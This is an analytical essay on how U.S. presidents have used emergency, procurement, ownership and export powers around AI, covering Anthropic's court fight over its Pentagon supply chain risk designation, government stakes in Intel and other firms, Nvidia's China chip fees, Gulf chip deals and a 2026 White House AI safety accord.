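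A president can also declare a national emergency, which unlocks more than a hundred powers in other laws. Congress can pass a resolution to end the emergency, but the president can veto it. Trump declared an energy emergency on January 20, 2025, and told the World Economic Forum three days later that he would use emergency declarations to get power plants for AI built quickly. The Interior Department then shortened some environmental reviews from a year or more to 28 days or less. In April, Trump cited demand from AI data centers when he told the Energy Department to make more use of its authority to keep power plants open. In May, the department stopped a Michigan coal plant from closing. That authority dates from 1935 and did not depend on the new declaration.

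Two other laws let officials exclude suppliers from government technology. Congress enacted the first after a 2010 Senate report on cyberattacks. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert sensitive military systems. The second, from 2018, covers risks from "any person". Companies have 60 days to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law, and must do so in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

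Officials can classify information under rules that presidents set by executive order. Congress made nuclear weapon design information secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out, but no comparable law covers AI.

### The limit set in 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that Truman had neither. The Defense Production Act then permitted some seizures, but Truman had not met its conditions. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president is strongest when acting with Congress's approval and weakest when acting against its will. He suspected the framers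 feared that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

The ruling restrains a president much less if they can cite one of the many broad security statutes Congress has passed. The legal dispute is then mostly about what the statute means, as it was in Anthropic's case.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the fullest account of the events, most of which are undisputed. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The military's terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical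 means of enforcing them. The Pentagon raised no security concern about the arrangement. It granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also argued publicly for such limits, including in a January 2026 essay. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

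Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

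Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized that restriction on contractors.

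On March 3 Hegseth signed formal designations under both supply chain laws. Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, had written the supporting analysis, a four-page memo, the day before. Under the department's regulations for the older law, the risk assessment should have come from its under secretary for intelligence. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

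### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and petitioned the D.C. Circuit on March 9. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions in the California case on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war directly affected how closely judges were willing to supervise the executive, at least at first.

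On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. The older law targets covert sabotage by an adversary, and Lin saw no resemblance between that and a company openly insisting on contract terms. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government abandoned that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, a distrust Michael had linked to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that officials had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had penalized it without first giving it a chance to respond.

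Anthropic relied on the steel seizure case to argue that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and it lost that claim. Lin thought the company had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly lacked authority to tell agencies to stop using a product. Anthropic's protection came instead from free speech, due process and the wording of a procurement law.

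On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way under the 2018 law, by 2 to 1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon would need new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

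Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion and deceit, because it appears in the law alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

Katsas's reading could apply to any AI developer, since all of them shape their models through training. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The full court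 had not decided whether to take the case as of November 20, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law stands, while Lin's judgment blocks the wider penalties.

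### Who decides, and what the government may do about a refusal

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can hold elected officials, but not a software company's executives, responsible for how the military fights. A supplier whose product runs throughout the armed forces could use its contract terms to make military policy. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called them in real time, which would be a poor way to run a military operation. If the law on surveillance is too permissive, Congress can change it. A defense secretary should not have to prove bad intent before ending the military's reliance on a supplier he distrusts.

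Most of this supports the Pentagon buying AI from another company. Amodei had offered to help it switch, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. Anthropic's best argument is that officials instead used a power meant for security threats against a domestic critic, and announced the punishment on social media before completing any formal process. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat too. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

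The government's case is strongest on subcontractors. If the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, other companies might still build it into the products they sell to the military. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules appeared to cover this. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. But the concern about subcontractors could justify at most excluding Claude from military systems, and would not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using it as well.

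Limiting the military to "all lawful uses" of AI is a weaker restriction than it seems, because it would still allow surveillance that courts and legislators have not yet addressed, such as searching location data that the government bought without a warrant.

### Secrecy and a Manhattan Project for AI

Some people who expect AI to be decisive want the government to develop it in secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a start-up could not keep its most important discoveries from Chinese spies. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would run some form of AGI project, with the core researchers working at a secure site. The commission that called for a Manhattan Project-like program in November 2024 proposed long-term contracts for AI companies and the highest priority rating available under the Defense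 Production Act, so its version would direct private firms more than replace them.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, describing it as similar in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is to use the Energy Department's supercomputers and data for scientific research with AI, which is far from a secret national effort to build AGI.

Guarding a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is much easier to justify. Someone who copies the weights gets a working model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. The RAND Corporation report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways an attacker might steal them and describes five levels of security, the highest designed to withstand the most capable governments. A company can protect its weights and still publish its safety tests, government contracts and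 rules for use. Protecting the research ideas behind a model reduces openness more, because it limits what scientists can tell one another and the public.

That kind of secrecy weakened congressional oversight of the original Manhattan Project without preventing Soviet espionage. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator leading an investigation of waste in war production, asked about a huge plant under construction in Washington State. The war secretary asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Truman received a full explanation only after he became president in April 1945. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, had been passing its secrets to the Soviet Union, which later became a rival of the United States.

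An AI project might be impossible to keep secret, since satellites can photograph large data centers. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would notice an American attempt to race to superintelligence and might sabotage it. Secrecy would then mostly keep Americans uninformed, giving them less chance to question the project's cost, safety or domestic uses.

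The Anthropic case involved much less secrecy but had similar problems. Under the older supply chain law, the defense secretary must tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters without this explanation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. The government then filed the entire record on the court's public docket, so it is hard to believe the material had been too sensitive to show the company earlier. The public heard about the proposed limits on military surveillance largely because both sides took the dispute to the press, and officials held that publicity against Anthropic.

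### Rivalry with China or domestic conflict?

The Anthropic dispute followed years of competition with China, so the timing is consistent with rivalry having caused it. But the rivalry had coexisted with the same two restrictions for about two years without any trouble. The dispute arose because the defense secretary wanted new contract terms and Anthropic criticized them in public.

Rivalry may partly explain Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use", because the demand was part of a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. The company's punishment is harder to explain by rivalry, since neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China in his post. Both complained about the company's ideology and its attempt to "strong-arm" the military.

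Officials' later actions also suggest that they did not seriously fear sabotage. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Cutting off a leading American developer also makes little sense as a way to compete with China. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, partly because they think Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

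The two courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's speech caused its exclusion, so the motive remains contested. Yet even the D.C. Circuit majority described a dispute over who controls a contract's terms, and such a dispute could have happened without a foreign competitor.

Officials have used much the same method in cases unrelated to AI, turning security and contracting powers against domestic critics. In 2025 Trump issued orders that suspended security clearances at several law firms linked to his opponents and targeted their clients' government contracts. District judges struck down four of those orders. Comparisons between countries are less informative, because few other democracies have a frontier AI company to put under this kind of pressure.

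The energy emergency has more varied causes. AI was one of its stated purposes, and data centers need a great deal of electricity. But Trump's order left wind and solar out of its definition of energy, although solar farms are among the quickest power sources to build. This exclusion fits his long-standing preference for fossil fuels better than a plan to win the AI race. He also declared emergencies over immigration and trade within a few months, so he was not declaring emergencies only because of AI.

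Proposals for a secret national project do come from rivalry. Their supporters cite China as the reason, and secrecy could at least help keep discoveries from it. But governments have adopted these measures least. Rivalry has so far contributed more to arguments for exceptional powers than to American officials' use of them.

Those cases could still matter in a later contest with China. If the September ruling stands, any future defense secretary will be able to exclude an AI supplier without showing that it meant harm, and could use that power against a Chinese front company or another American critic.

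## Is the United States moving toward state-directed industry?

The Pentagon was acting as a dissatisfied customer when it penalized Anthropic. The Commerce Department had taken a different role in the AI supply chain in August 2025, when it became a part owner of the American chipmaker Intel.

Governments can influence companies through subsidies, regulation, ownership or command. A subsidy pays a company to do more of something than it otherwise would, such as building factories at home. Regulation sets rules for every company of a certain kind. Ownership gives the state a share of one company's profits and usually some votes. Command means ordering a company to make something or forbidding it to close a plant. Ownership doesn't always bring more control than a subsidy, because a grant with strict conditions may constrain a company more than a shareholder who never objects. State capitalism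 is a market economy in which the government owns, directs or bargains with major firms for political ends.

### From grants to shares

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for semiconductor factories and equipment and $11 billion for research. The law lets the Commerce Department offer direct funding, loans or loan guarantees, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). Companies apply under published criteria, and the department pays them as they meet milestones such as finishing a building or reaching a minimum level of production. The Biden administration also required some recipients to share unexpectedly high profits, mainly to make them forecast honestly, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *State Capitalism in America* (2025).

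The second Trump administration kept the program but began asking companies for equity. When setting the size of an award, the department now considers whether the company will provide equity.

Intel was the first big case. In August 2025 Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, and then met him at the White House on August 11. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes what followed, citing court documents reported by WIRED. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also advised the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Intel's directors recorded that the proposed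 terms were not attractive as they stood, but approved a deal two days later.

The US government received 9.9 percent of Intel in return for releasing $8.9 billion that the company had already been awarded. About $5.7 billion came from Intel's CHIPS Act award, and $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for defense. The government has no seat on the board and has agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deal also gives the government an option to buy more shares.

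The government's stake in Intel has done very well so far. It was worth about $41 billion in late October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Since the government had already promised Intel the money as grants, taxpayers got the shares at no extra cost, but Intel's other shareholders now own a smaller part of the company.

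But the government may have given up some control over what Intel does with the money. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Intel received billions of dollars with "no meaningful strings attached". If so, the department traded a subsidy that depended on Intel's progress for a mostly passive shareholding.

### Is the Intel stake legal?

The CHIPS legislation does not list buying shares among the forms of assistance it allows. In 2018, by contrast, Congress expressly let the Development Finance Corporation, the government's development bank, take minority stakes, which is why the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* does not count that agency's investments. A defender of the Intel deal could answer that a power to give money on conditions includes a power to ask for shares in return. The Biden administration's profit-sharing rule is a partial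 precedent, though it did not make the government an owner.

In March 2026 Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department on Intel's behalf over the sale of a 10% stake to the government. He called the deal extortion in his *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The department moved the case from Delaware's business court to a federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). A judge is due to hear it on December 10.

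A former Pentagon official for industrial policy welcomed the suit, writing in the Financial Times that Intel's shareholders were doing what Congress seemed unable to do. But shareholders are an unreliable substitute for Congress. They may not want to sue over a stake that comes with money and political support, and their interest in the value of their shares may differ from the public's interest in who controls federal spending.

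### MP Materials, US Steel and the growing list

The Pentagon's investment in MP Materials gives it more influence over the company, which runs the only rare earth mine in the United States. Rare earths are metals used in the magnets of motors and weapons. In July 2025 the Pentagon invested $400 million under the Defense Production Act and became the largest shareholder, with about 15 percent. It also promised price support and long-term purchases of magnets from a plant that had not yet been built. The Washington Examiner's *State your business* suggests these promises could give the Pentagon control over the plant's production and prices. MP Materials warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the arrangement unauthorized.

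When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel for $14.9 billion in 2025, the US government took a golden share, a small or nominal holding with special rights, rather than ordinary shares. The government can veto certain business decisions but receives no share of the profits. Of these three arrangements, the US Steel deal is the closest to government command, although it cost the government no money and has little to do with AI.

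More deals followed. Hillman (2026), in *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, counted 37 investments announced between January 2025 and July 30, 2026, worth $27.6 billion, nearly a third of it in Intel. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 by late October, involving more than 40 companies. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, notes that no agency publishes an official list, so these counts come from outside the government. They also differ in whether they include items such as unused options to buy shares.

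In computing, most of the deals came in 2026. In May the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give nine quantum computing companies about $2 billion in return for minority stakes, though the size of the stakes was still being negotiated, according to Particle News. Half of the money would go to IBM for a quantum chip factory in Albany, New York. In June the department awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to search for new chipmaking materials. The government would receive a "minority, non-controlling" stake, according to NIST (2026), the agency that runs the program. In July the Department of Commerce (2026) offered $874 million to seven companies working on chip packaging, memory and related technology. Each had to provide equity, according to Global Trade Alert's *CHIPS Act funding for seven compute supply chain companies* (2026).

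These companies supply hardware and materials for computing, and none is a leading developer of frontier models. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies. The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026) presents the bill as a left-wing counterpart to Trump's policy. It would create far more state ownership than the Intel deal did, but Congress would have to pass it.

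### How China's policies may have changed American ones

In 2022 the political scientists Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai offered an explanation for why countries that had long favored open markets were intervening in them. They describe a "security dilemma", in which one state's attempt to make itself safer makes others feel less safe. The term usually refers to weapons, but *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* applies it to companies.

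Pearson and her coauthors begin with the Chinese Communist Party's fears. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 exposed China's dependence on exports, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying exposed its dependence on foreign technology. The party responded by tightening its control over business. It also launched an industrial plan in 2015 to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers and passed a law in 2017 requiring organizations to assist intelligence work. Pearson and her coauthors think these measures were largely defensive. But foreign governments could no longer distinguish Chinese companies from the party-state, so they started to treat ordinary investments as possible threats.

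American reviews of foreign takeovers tightened quickly. In 2015 the committee that screens them approved Chinese purchases of two American chip companies, for $640 million and $1.9 billion. A year later Barack Obama blocked a Chinese-backed bid for the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment. In 2018 Congress extended the committee's powers to some investments that did not give the investor control. As these restrictions grew, Xi Jinping told his country that self-reliance "is not a bad thing", and China put more effort into it. Each government could therefore cite the other's precautions to justify its own.

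Most of the evidence in Pearson and colleagues concerns restrictions on Chinese companies, but they also describe a second reaction, in which American officials imitated China's industrial policy, including through the CHIPS Act. They quote a State Department adviser who felt "backed into a more intrusive set of government policies". China had itself based its 2015 industrial plan partly on a German one.

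Pearson and her coauthors also consider whether companies had lobbied for protection. This fits poorly with the evidence, because American business groups mostly opposed breaking ties with China, and the chip industry's trade association warned that losing a market worth about a third of the industry's revenue would be disastrous. It is harder to rule out that the United States would resist any rising power. Pearson and her coauthors accept that this explanation is consistent with their evidence, but argue that it does not predict a conflict fought mainly over companies.

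Their theory explains investment screening and subsidies for domestic factories better than it explains the Intel stake. The United States could have reduced its dependence on foreign chips by paying Intel the grant it had already promised, without taking shares in return.

### Arguments over the stakes

The case for public investment rests on how few suppliers there are. Taiwan makes over 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and CSIS describes Intel as the only US-headquartered company that can make them. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths. Private investors may avoid a mine or factory that has to compete with foreign companies whose governments cover their losses. CSIS argues that public money can fill this gap and draw in private investors, as it may have done at Intel. It also argues that government-held shares let taxpayers profit if the company recovers.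 Grants lack this advantage, leaving the public with the risk and shareholders with most of the gain.

These benefits are a reason for the state to fund chipmaking, but less clearly a reason to choose one company. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that a new chipmaker would have to compete with one the government partly owns. The Commerce Department also enforces export controls on the whole industry, so it now regulates Intel's rivals while holding Intel's shares. Shapiro's remark about customers suggests how officials could use this position, even without a seat on the board. Intel itself warned that customers and foreign governments could react badly to the deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel warns shareholders that the US government's 10% stake could hurt*.

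Political favoritism is the more serious danger for democracy. A company rejected by a program with published criteria has grounds to complain, but it has almost none when the government bargains privately. An executive who depends on the president's goodwill may also avoid criticizing the administration or supporting its opponents. *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* (Lincicome, 2026) makes the broader free-market objection that such state involvement threatens the dynamism behind American prosperity. The Council on Foreign Relations is less opposed to public ownership and recommends that Congress authorize it through a single investment fund with professional managers and an independent board.

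Another reply to the critics is that the American state has always shaped industry and now does so openly. CSIS notes that the Lincoln administration gave railroad companies land and money, that the navy and the Justice Department made companies pool their radio patents, which led to the creation of RCA, and that airmail contracts helped build the aircraft industry. The Cold War "contract state" that Friedberg described also depended on public money. In the 1970s and in 2008, the government rescued individual companies.

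This history shows that intervention is compatible with American democracy, but the recent deals differ from most of it. In the past, the government usually supported a whole industry or temporarily took over a failing company. It is now acquiring lasting stakes in selected companies when there is no economic crisis. The practice is also not especially open, because the public needs think tanks to find out what the government owns and a lawsuit to learn how it got its largest holding.

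### Did AI rivalry cause the change?

The CHIPS Act and the share purchases came after the AI race began, and officials have said they want to reduce dependence on China and secure the supply of chips. Supporting Intel fits those aims, but other decisions fit them less well. For example, the Commerce Department has canceled awards for $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress provided for chip research, and GAO warned that the country could remain reliant on others without a detailed plan to replace the lost programs.

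The pattern across industries suggests that more than AI is involved. Of the five companies that won CHIPS Act manufacturing awards between August 2025 and mid-July 2026, three mine or refine metals or make magnets. Rivalry with China can explain those awards, but mostly through defense and trade. It is a poor explanation for the veto over US Steel, whose buyer came from an allied country, or for the 35 percent stake that 金融界 reports in a company competing for Venezuelan oil business.

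Allied countries also have public investment funds, though they compete much less in frontier AI. The Council on Foreign Relations lists Bpifrance in France, the National Wealth Fund in Britain and similar bodies in Belgium and Ireland. France created Bpifrance in 2012, five years before China published its AI plan. CSIS notes that Japanese and South Korean companies have long had strong government support. State investment is common among democracies, so by that standard the United States is becoming more like its allies as well as more like China. The pressure on Intel's board is harder to explain as following European practice.

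Biden and Trump both faced competition from China and used the same chip program, but Biden mostly offered grants under published rules, while Trump asked for shares and pressed one company's directors to accept. Rivalry with China probably explains why both spent public money on chips. Trump's decision to make the government an owner owes more to his own approach to business, which also produced the 2025 agreement to take a portion of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in China.

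## How much power do presidents and AI executives hold between them?

Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, negotiated the terms on which the company could sell one of its best chips to China. Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that Trump first asked for 50 percent of the proceeds, and that they agreed on 25 after Huang offered 15 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Political scientists use "personalism" to mean the concentration of power in a leader rather than in a party, office or set of rules, and most of their work on it concerns dictators.

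In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz measured personalism in autocracies year by year from 1946 to 2010. They asked eight yes-or-no questions about each regime, including whether the leader personally controlled the security services, chose the members of the ruling party's executive committee, or had created a paramilitary force outside the regular army. A statistical model turned the answers into a score between 0 and 1. The score can rise while one ruler is in office, so a one-party state can become personalist without changing its constitution.

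Some of these questions would mislead in a democracy, where presidents routinely choose the heads of security agencies. For *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Wright therefore studied governing parties. They asked, for example, whether the leader had founded the party and whether the leader had previously held office in it. They used facts from before the leader came to power so that the score would not just reflect damage done afterwards. Democracies with more personalist ruling parties were more likely to backslide, probably because politicians rarely resist a leader to whom they owe their careers. A high score does not make backsliding certain, though. Emmanuel Macron founded the party that brought him to power in 2017, and France has remained a democracy. Trump took over a party that was more than 160 years old, but he had never held office in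 it.

Neither measure covers how leaders deal with companies, so the evidence on AI has to come from the deals themselves.

### The chip payments

If a law set a 25 percent charge on a type of chip, manufacturers could work out the cost in advance, competitors would pay the same rate, and the president would need Congress to change it. None of this is true of a rate that the president agrees with one chief executive, which binds only that executive's company. On $10 billion of sales, the gap between Trump's opening demand and the final rate would be worth $2.5 billion, and its size depended on how well Huang negotiated.

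The first such deal, in August 2025, covered weaker chips. The administration had stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China that April, citing national security. It then let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Trump had wanted 20 percent, according to Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue*. No company had ever promised a share of its revenue in exchange for permission to export, according to a Financial Times report cited in Axios' *Trump's command capitalism playbook signals a new economic era*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked why the government should not expand it, as Fortune (2025) reported.

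The Constitution forbids Congress from taxing exports, and the 2018 export control law bars fees for considering a license application. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), several former officials doubted that the deal was legal, and one serving official said the licenses did not mention the payment. A court reviewing the licenses would therefore not have found the payment, the deal's most questionable term.

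The later terms looked more like law. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, for a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In January the Commerce Department issued a rule for chips below certain limits on processing and memory speed. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes those limits as fairly narrowly tailored to the same two products. The fee became a tariff on advanced chips imported for customers outside the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). TTNews' *Trump Backs Nvidia Deal With China, Adds Chip Tariff* explains that Nvidia's H200s come from Taiwan, so the government can collect the money by having them pass through the United States. That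 probably makes the charge easier to defend as a tax on imports. Publishing the terms was an improvement, but the rule was still tailored to the companies that had made the deal.

The government has earned very little from H200 sales so far. In July 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). A month later Nvidia still expected no data-center revenue there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). The precedent of charging a fee on these sales matters more than the amount raised. Competition with China also doesn't explain the payments well, because a chip that would help the Chinese military helps it just as much after Nvidia has paid a fee.

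### The Gulf agreements and other leaders

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a "diffusion rule" that sorted countries into groups and capped how many advanced chips most of them could import. In May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, just as the president began a tour of the Gulf. Huang, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman joined him for part of it.

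During the tour, Trump and the Emirati president announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia became partners in its first large section. In return, the United Arab Emirates promised to fund data centers in the United States at least as large as its own. Humain, Saudi Arabia's new state AI company, announced purchases from Nvidia and AMD the same week. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

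Power is even more personal on the Gulf side. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both G42 and the state-backed investment fund MGX. Two weeks before the chip agreement, news emerged that MGX would make a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by the Trump family. The New York Times examined the two deals and found no evidence that either was offered in return for the other. Outsiders can rarely establish more than that about private bargains. Under the diffusion rule, they could at least have compared the Emirates' chip allowance with that of similar countries.

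American officials argued that if the United States refused to sell, the Gulf states would buy from China's Huawei instead. Rivalry is therefore a better explanation here than for the chip payments, although the officials' argument would have supported a published rule with conditions equally well.

Elected leaders elsewhere also deal directly with AI companies. In December 2025 President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador, who founded his own ruling party, agreed with Musk's xAI to bring its Grok chatbot to more than a million public school students. Britain's technology secretary signed a memorandum with Altman in July 2025 on using OpenAI's systems in public services, but that agreement was between a department and a company, the government published it, and it left Britain free to buy from others. Foreign governments can also end up dealing with the American president personally. Japan's investment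 pledge under its 2025 trade deal is to be distributed "at President Trump's direction", according to a White House fact sheet quoted by Axios.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's preferred name for AI) with six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia, and Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX.

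The idea for the pledge came from Zuckerberg, one of the signers. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg sat next to the House speaker, Mike Johnson, and afterwards circulated a draft while Huang gathered support. Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the pledge, but neither company signed.

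The companies promised four layers of control over their frontier models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They had no deadlines until December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the agreed dates.

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from hacking other systems | Plan and timeline by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
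| An internal team to check that the controls work | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for completing an audit |
| An independent committee of the board to oversee the controls and audits | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The signers and the president's advisers disagree about what the accord achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's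 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

A voluntary pledge is not in itself a sign of personalism. The Biden administration also collected them, including one the White House (2024) announced that July. The accord is also more like a rule than the Nvidia deal is, because all six companies accepted the same published terms, but unlike a rule, it can't be enforced.

An agreement is also less voluntary when the government has many ways to hurt a company that refuses. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". One of the task force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the memo behind the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, and a company deciding whether to cooperate would remember that case. But the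 companies had influence too. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. No evidence ties that gift to the accord, but few other people with views on AI safety can give as much.

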